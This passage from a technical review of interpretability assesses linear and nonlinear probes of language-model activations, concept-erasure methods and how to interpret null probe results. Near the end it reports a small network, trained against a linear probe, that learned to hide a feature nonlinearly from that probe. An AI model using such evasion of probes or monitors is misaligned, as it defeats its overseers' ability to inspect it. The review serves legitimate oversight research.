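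Other results suggest treating even those four with caution. Two of the methods for combining tokens are both defined as using the first token's vector, yet their average AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.66. Another method averages the tokens within each quarter of the passage, then averages the four results. This should give almost the same vector as averaging all the tokens at once, but it scored 0.010 higher across the benchmark. Unexplained differences this large matter when the threshold is 0.03.

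### Scores below chance

The five concepts with supposedly negative gaps are causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation density. Agarwal describes both probes as performing near chance on these concepts and concludes that the models' representations are the limiting factor. A reader might take these as null results that a richer probe has confirmed.

But four of the five have reported average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.41, too far below 0.5 to be chance with this many passages. As in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe that consistently ranks examples backwards has learned something other than the intended concept.

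The way the data was constructed is a likely explanation. For these concepts, each negative passage is a copy of a positive one with the relevant words removed or replaced. Suppose the training set has a passage about whales that contains "because", and the test set has its copy without "because". A probe that has learned to label this whale passage positive will get the copy wrong. If cross-validation often separated such pairs, both probes would score below chance, and the neural network could well score lowest because it memorises more easily.

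Averaging makes the problem worse. In a passage of 400 tokens, a single "because" contributes only 1/400 of the average, and the two versions are otherwise nearly identical. A linear probe on the token "because" itself would almost certainly detect the word. These scores therefore show that averages over long passages are poorly suited to detecting a few small words, but they provide very little evidence about whether the models encode causation or contrast.

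### A gap that doesn't measure nonlinearity

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports much larger gaps. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer to see which token would score highest. Billa compared it with a neural network that adjusts the activation vector before passing it to the same output layer. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B.

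| Task | Example | Logit lens | Neural network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | 0.280 | 1.000 | 0.720 |
| Sequences | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 0.711 | 0.954 | 0.243 |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | 0.686 | 0.904 | 0.218 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as big is to" | 0.451 | 0.629 | 0.178 |
| Word changes | "The opposite of hot is" | 0.512 | 0.647 | 0.135 |

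The differences are even greater in earlier layers. For sequences, the neural network was 91% accurate at layer 5, while the logit lens scored zero on every task through layer 15. Billa calls this "genuine nonlinear encoding".

The logit lens is linear apart from rescaling, but it isn't trained to find the concept. It reads only the directions the final layer uses, so it will miss a concept that an earlier layer stores linearly along other directions. Billa's other results suggest that this happened. A trained logistic regression was over 93% accurate at every layer. Adding a trained linear correction to the logit lens raised its accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698.

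These figures are therefore not linearity gaps, which compare a richer probe with a *trained* linear one. The neural network may also have computed some of the answers itself. It had about 2.4 million weights and only a few hundred training prompts per task. A prompt that mentions Paris also contains enough information to produce "France", even if the model has not retrieved it.

The logit lens's accuracy predicts how well steering works. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, its best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering, depending on the model. In early layers, where logistic regression already succeeded, steering had no effect. A linear probe can read a concept many layers before the concept lies along directions that the output layer can use.

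### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Concepts | Models | Probes compared | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 yes-or-no labels | Gemma-2-9B | two linear, three nonlinear | none | logistic regression most often best |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 46 of the same labels | Gemma-2-9B | linear at last token, attention-pooled | none | attention-pooled better by at least 0.03 on 5 |
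| Li and Subramani | word identity and inflection | 25, in six languages | linear, small neural network | none | neural network slightly more accurate on word identity, but less selective |
| Agarwal | 17 concepts | three | linear, small neural network | gap of 0.03 | 6 flagged in two models, 2 of them contradictorily |
| Billa | 5 tasks | Gemma-2-2B | logit lens, neural network | none | gaps of 0.135 to 0.720, but not against a trained linear probe |

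The rows can't be combined into a single percentage because they use different scores, and only Agarwal fixed a threshold in advance. The clearest candidates for nonlinear encodings are frustration, toxicity, deference and sentiment, but the only evidence for them is one small neural network on averaged activations. Sentiment is doubtful because it missed the threshold in Mistral.

Studies of single topics mostly find that richer probes add little, as in Aiersilan's tests on hallucination and Bao and colleagues' probes for truth in larger models. In Malik and ElSherief's work on personas, a linear probe was enough to detect a persona, and neural networks did clearly better only on what remained after every direction a linear probe could find was removed.

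### Rare concepts

Most of the concepts in these comparisons are common in text, which may make them easier to read linearly. The earlier examples suggest this, since two models represented countries and their capitals linearly, but researchers found no representation for companies and their chief executives. If this pattern is general, failing to find an obscure fact with a linear probe is weaker evidence of a nonlinear encoding than failing to find a familiar one, because the model is more likely never to have learned the obscure fact.

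Li and Subramani also found that frequency strongly affected their probes' accuracy. The probes were highly accurate on common words and inflections and made most of their errors on rarer ones. Comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms were the hardest inflections, and Turkish, which has many rare word forms, was the language most sensitive to frequency.

The probe has fewer examples of rare words to learn from, so its accuracy on them would fall even if the models encoded every word equally well. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the models encode rare words less linearly. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the probe the same number of examples of common and rare words and checking whether the difference remains.

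### Is any variable known to be nonlinear?

In August 2025, researchers knew of no nonlinear encoding that an intervention had shown a pretrained language model to use. Interventions had shown that small recurrent networks use nonlinear encodings called onion codes, but those networks were trained from scratch on a single task.

The main 2026 results don't clearly change this. The curves that represent character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the mean of a list of numbers in Llama both affect the output, but linear probes recover both quantities well. Binding comes closest to needing more than a linear probe, but only the comparison between tokens is nonlinear, and linear methods can find the tags. For the concepts Agarwal flagged, there is no comparable evidence from interventions that the models use a nonlinear form.

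The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that nonlinear encodings are rare. Most interventions add, remove or exchange directions, which makes it much easier to confirm a linear encoding than a nonlinear one. Arbitrary nonlinear maps are too permissive, since Sutter and colleagues showed that they can fit an algorithm even to a network with random weights. A convincing example would need a nonlinear map that is restricted enough to fail on networks that don't implement the algorithm, but still predicts the effects of new interventions on one that does.

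### Why no survey gives the true share

A survey could estimate the share of nonlinear concepts by sampling at random from all the concepts a model uses, but nobody has a list of them. Researchers instead choose named concepts that people or simple rules can label, such as sentiment or the country a city is in. At least one model tracks the number of characters in a line, which few people would have thought to look for, and models may also track quantities that nobody has named.

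Past success also influences which concepts researchers test. Many of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets come from earlier probing studies, including Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places and artworks, where linear probes were already known to work well. They added some datasets that they expected to be hard, but a concept that is hard for people isn't necessarily encoded nonlinearly in a model.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model uses 1,000 concepts and encodes 100 of them (10%) nonlinearly. If a survey has a 50% chance of including each linear concept but only a 5% chance of including each nonlinear one, it will contain about 450 linear concepts and five nonlinear ones, so the nonlinear share will be about 1.1%. If the richer probe detects only three of the five, the reported share falls to 0.7%.

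The share also depends on what counts as one concept. Of the 113 datasets, 21 are about whether a text contains a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". Three are about American states and three about time zones. Counting each group as one concept would give the remaining datasets more weight and could change the share considerably. Adding 100 more phrases to the survey would make linear encodings look more common, but we would learn nothing new.

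Searching without labels avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for circles and found only five. Sparse autoencoders represent activations as sums of directions, so they may break up a nonlinear code or miss it.

A survey can also overstate the share of nonlinear concepts if its labels differ slightly from what the model linearly encodes. Someone who probed the Othello network only for black and white discs would have found a large gap between linear and richer probes on every tile, and might have counted 64 nonlinear concepts. With the labels "mine" and "yours", they would have counted none. Any of Agarwal's four remaining concepts could be a similar case.

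## Trials in which presence or absence is known

Experimenters can avoid the sampling problem of surveys by deciding in advance whether a concept is present, which lets them count a probe's misses and false alarms. Some have erased a concept from activations so that linear probes are sure to miss it but other probes may still find it. Others have built a concept into a small network or used labels that correspond to no concept.

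### Erasing a concept for every linear probe

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives a formula that hides a concept from linear probes. The formula is based on a theorem that a linear probe cannot achieve a lower average loss than a constant answer if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. The theorem holds for any convex loss, including those that logistic regression and least-squares regression minimise.

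One half of the proof follows from the loss being convex. Within a class, the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the average score. If all classes have the same average vector, a linear probe gives them the same average score, so a probe that gave every example that score would do at least as well as the original. The exclusive-or and distance-from-the-origin examples meet this condition because both classes in each example average to (0, 0).

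The guarantee covers probes trained in the usual way but not every linear score, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out for AUROC. Suppose all the "no" examples lie at 0, three quarters of the "yes" examples lie at 1 and the rest lie at −3. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives position a weight of zero. But ranking the examples by position gives an AUROC of 0.75.

For a yes-or-no concept, the erasure formula simplifies to

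$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The fraction measures how far a vector lies towards "yes", after correcting for correlations between coordinates. Subtracting that multiple of $\delta$ makes the two averages equal. Among all edits of the form $Ph + b$ that do this, it changes the vectors least. It turns the earlier mixture $(S+N,\ N)$ into $(N, N)$ in a single step.

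Belrose and colleagues applied the method to gender in BERT's activations for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than by guessing, while its accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. For parts of speech, the method removed 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable.

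### What nonlinear probes recover afterwards

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) measured how much gender information remains after linear erasure. They used word vectors from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, and labelled the words as male-biased or female-biased. They chose a single direction whose removal would make a linear classifier fail, removed it from the vectors, and trained other classifiers on the result.

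Most of these were kernel classifiers, which measure how similar a new vector is to the training vectors and can therefore draw curved boundaries. Before the erasure, every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The table shows accuracy afterwards.

| Classifier | Accuracy after linear erasure |
|---|---|
| Linear | 54% |
| Small neural network | 97% |
| Polynomial kernel | 98% |
| Gaussian kernel | 96% |
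| Laplace kernel | 93% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 49% |
| Equal mixture of all the kernels | 49% |

The linear result is close to null although the gender label remains almost fully recoverable. The last two rows may be more worrying, because those classifiers are nonlinear and also failed to recover the label. A researcher who followed the linear probe with a sigmoid kernel would have had two null results and might have concluded that the label was absent.

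Ravfogel and colleagues also tried to hide gender from the nonlinear classifiers. Each kernel implicitly expands a vector into many new features, and they removed one direction from that expanded space. This often worked against a classifier that used the same kernel. Polynomial kernels averaged 59% after erasure with identical settings. But a polynomial kernel with different settings still scored 98%, and the small neural network scored 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure.

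It is less clear that models use the surviving traces. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech before every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. If nonlinear traces of parts of speech survived, as they did for gender in GloVe, the model could not use them to offset this increase, because its later layers had been trained to use the linear form and their weights were fixed.

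### Attempts to erase everything

Testing a probe on vectors known to lack a concept would be simple if one could remove the concept completely. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that complete removal is impractical without damaging the rest of the vector, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vector could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no practical probe would find it.

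Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, came closer than earlier methods. Their measure of dependence builds on the largest covariance that any two suitable functions can achieve:

$$\max_{f,\,g}\ \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),\ g(z)\big),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $z$ the concept. If this is zero for a rich enough family of functions, $h$ and $z$ are independent and no probe can succeed. The functions must also be smooth. Without that limit, some function would always fit the accidents of a finite sample, even if the concept were absent.

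Obliviator trains a network in several rounds to reduce this dependence. On BERT, the accuracy of predicting gender or dialect was still 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods, depending on the dataset, but close to chance after Obliviator.

When Akbari and colleagues tried to erase an attribute in one round with a four-layer network, small neural networks trained as probes performed at chance, but a Gaussian-kernel classifier scored about 80% on the same vectors. After the researchers compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions, the neural networks matched the kernel classifier's accuracy. The original vectors still contained the information, and the neural networks had missed it because they were hard to train.

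Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compress each activation vector into a shorter code and train a decoder to rebuild the vector from the code and the concept's label. Since the decoder gets the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages dependence between the code and the label. On BERT, this reduced accuracy in predicting gender to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always answering "male", and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. On a small Llama model, gender accuracy was still about 63% at the setting they highlight.

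Their toxicity experiment gives a particularly clear example of probes missing information that is present. They took activations from Qwen2.5-7B for toxic and non-toxic prompts and applied MiMiC, a method that matches the mean and covariance of one group to those of the other. Newly trained probes then told the groups apart with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8% on the original activations. Predicting toxicity from each prompt's topic alone would give 71.4%, so one could reasonably have concluded that the activations held no information about toxicity beyond what the topic reveals.

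But MiMiC's map is invertible. When Simai and colleagues undid it and trained new probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Undoing an invertible map adds no information. The first layer of a neural network could have undone this one, because it only mixes and shifts coordinates. The missing 13.6 points are therefore due to how the probes trained.

These methods can't guarantee that a concept is absent, because their theorems describe an ideal outcome that training may not reach. The main evidence of absence is that strong probes fail to find the concept, so it would be circular to use these cases to measure how often the concept is really absent when those probes find nothing. Erasure trials are much better at exposing misses, because if any sound probe finds the concept, the probes that didn't find it must have missed it.

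### A feature planted in a small classifier

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle about a network that detects eight features of a short text: numbers, questions, colours, food, sentiment, countries, people and body parts. It detects each with over 95% accuracy. One of its hidden layers represents each text as 64 numbers, and solvers had to find which feature that layer does not store linearly.

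One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network for each feature. For seven features, both had AUROCs of at least 0.995. For countries, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the neural network 0.987.

The solver then tested explanations, starting with the simplest. None of 63 logical combinations of two other features matched the country label in more than 51.2% of texts. Assigning each text to the nearer of the two class averages gave 49.5% accuracy. The length of the activation vector predicted the label better, with an AUROC of 0.79 when shorter vectors counted as "country". This suggested that the label was encoded by distance, though not equally in every direction.

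A quadratic probe on the eight leading principal components reached an AUROC of 0.973. Its weights for products of coordinates form a symmetric matrix, so this part of the probe is a weighted sum of squared projections onto the matrix's eigenvectors. One eigenvector had a weight more than three times as large as any other, and by itself gave an AUROC of 0.944. It was close to the direction of the linear probe for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87.

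In idealised form, the network arranges the four kinds of text like this:

| Mentions food? | Mentions a country? | Position along the food direction |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 3 |
| yes | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | −1 |
| no | no | −3 |

The sign of the position shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. Texts with and without a country both average to zero, so the linear probe fails, as the theorem above predicts. Squaring the position separates the two classes, and in the real network the squared food score predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and countries were almost perfectly independent in the data, so the network wasn't using a correlation between them.

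The same solver then trained a new network against a linear probe, adjusting the network so that the probe could not read the country label from a two-number layer. The final linear AUROC was 0.519, while a small neural network reached 0.974 and the classifier's own accuracy on countries was 94.9%. Texts that mentioned countries formed two separate clumps with the other texts between them, though nobody had specified that arrangement. Belrose and colleagues had left open whether a network prevented from encoding a concept linearly could learn to encode it nonlinearly instead. This tiny network did, which matters if developers ever train models against linear probes.

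The puzzle is a very limited measure of sensitivity. The linear probe found seven of eight features, but the designers chose that ratio. The neural network found all eight, but a probe with a true sensitivity of only 69% would find all eight 5% of the time. Ruling out a sensitivity below 95% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row on independently chosen concepts.

### Concepts known to be absent

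The easiest way to create an absent concept is to shuffle the labels. A researcher can refit the probe to many shuffled versions of the labels and count a detection only when the score on the original labels beats 95% of the shuffled scores. The false-alarm rate on meaningless labels is then about 5%, however flexible the probe is.

Chance will inflate a probe's accuracy if the researcher tries several versions and keeps the best without doing the same for the shuffled labels. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy from ten runs, three with neural networks and seven with kernel classifiers, which is sensible when the aim is to expose leaks. But with balanced random labels and 100 test examples, the best of ten independent probes would average about 57.7%. With 10,000 test examples it would average only 50.8%, so the problem mostly affects small test sets.

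If a flexible probe cannot fit even its training data, Akbari and colleagues also treat that as a sign that erasure has worked, though they warn against making the probe too flexible for this test.

Shuffled labels don't test for a more troublesome kind of absence, in which the text determines the concept but the model never computed it. In tests of this kind, the results for richer probes range from no false alarms to almost all false alarms. The two-layer probe gained little on the randomised Othello network, but the rank-1 quadratic probe itself computed agreement that Pythia had not, and the most flexible alignment maps fitted language models with random weights.

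Those experiments differ in how much of the answer the activations already contain and in how much the probe can compute. None of them tests many absent concepts, so there is no general false-alarm rate for richer probes. A figure such as 20% is an assumption, which a researcher has to replace with a rate measured in trials on the probe, layer and type of concept in question.

### Turning sensitivity into a probability

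Suppose a researcher knows a probe's sensitivity $s$ and its false-alarm rate $f$, and starts with a probability $p$ that the concept is present. After a null result, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{null}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the odds are even, with 100 concepts present and 100 absent. A probe with 90% sensitivity misses 10 of the present concepts, and with a 5% false alarm rate it correctly finds nothing for 95 of the absent ones. Of the 105 null results, 10 are wrong, or about 10%. The table adds the less sensitive linear probe from the earlier invented example and a new, richer probe.

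| Probe | Sensitivity | False alarms | Chance of presence after a null | Chance of presence after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, few misses | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Linear, many misses | 60% | 5% | 30% | 92% |
| Richer | 95% | 20% | 6% | 83% |

How much the richer probe improves on a linear null depends on the linear probe's sensitivity, which is usually the figure nobody has measured.

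The starting probability matters at least as much. With 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, a researcher who gets a null result should think there is about a 1% chance that the concept is present if they started at 10%, but a 49% chance if they started at 90%. The Othello network played almost perfectly, so it very likely had an internal representation of the board. Someone who started out 99% sure of this should still have been 91% sure after such a null result.

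A second null result adds evidence only if the two probes tend to miss different concepts. If two probes with these rates made independent errors, a null from both would lower the chance that the concept is present from 50% to about 1%. If they always missed the same concepts and raised the same false alarms, the chance would stay at 10%, as it was after one null. The sigmoid kernel and the mixture of kernels both failed on the same GloVe vectors, so independence is a poor default assumption.

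A single sensitivity figure also depends on an unstated assumption about how often models use nonlinear codes. Suppose a linear probe detects 99% of concepts with linear codes and 5% of those with nonlinear codes. Its overall sensitivity is 90% if about one concept in ten has a nonlinear code, and 60% if about four in ten do. Surveys can't establish that share, so a researcher who quotes 90% is in effect guessing that it is about one in ten.

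### Whether a measured sensitivity carries over

A probe can be sensitive to one kind of code and still miss another. The kernel classifiers that found nothing in the erased GloVe vectors had all scored above 99% on the original ones, so validating them on the originals would have given unwarranted confidence in their null results.

Generalizing from planted codes to learned ones carries the same risk. A small neural network read the puzzle's country feature almost perfectly, but a similar probe failed on the onion codes of narrow recurrent networks. People who plant a feature tend to choose a code they can describe, such as distance from zero, which a standard richer probe can often read. Codes produced by training may not suit such a probe.

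Erased concepts are unrepresentative in a different way. Erasure leaves a remainder of a concept that used to be linearly readable, and the network never relied on that remainder. It could therefore be fainter than a code that later layers use, in which case erasure trials would underestimate a probe's sensitivity. But these trials also give the probe a single vector known to contain the answer. If the relevant information in a real study is at another token or in the relation between two tokens, the trials would overestimate the probe's sensitivity.

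The planted feature was also prominent, because the classifier had to report it for every text. A language model may use a concept in only one sentence out of thousands, and the concept may account for little of the variance in its activations. A more realistic trial would plant the same concept at several strengths and in several encodings, use a network as wide as the one under study, and train the probe on no more labelled examples than the real study has. Failure on an encoding that resembles a suspected one would be good evidence that the probe is unfit, but even in this trial, success would not show that the probe can find encodings nobody had thought to plant.
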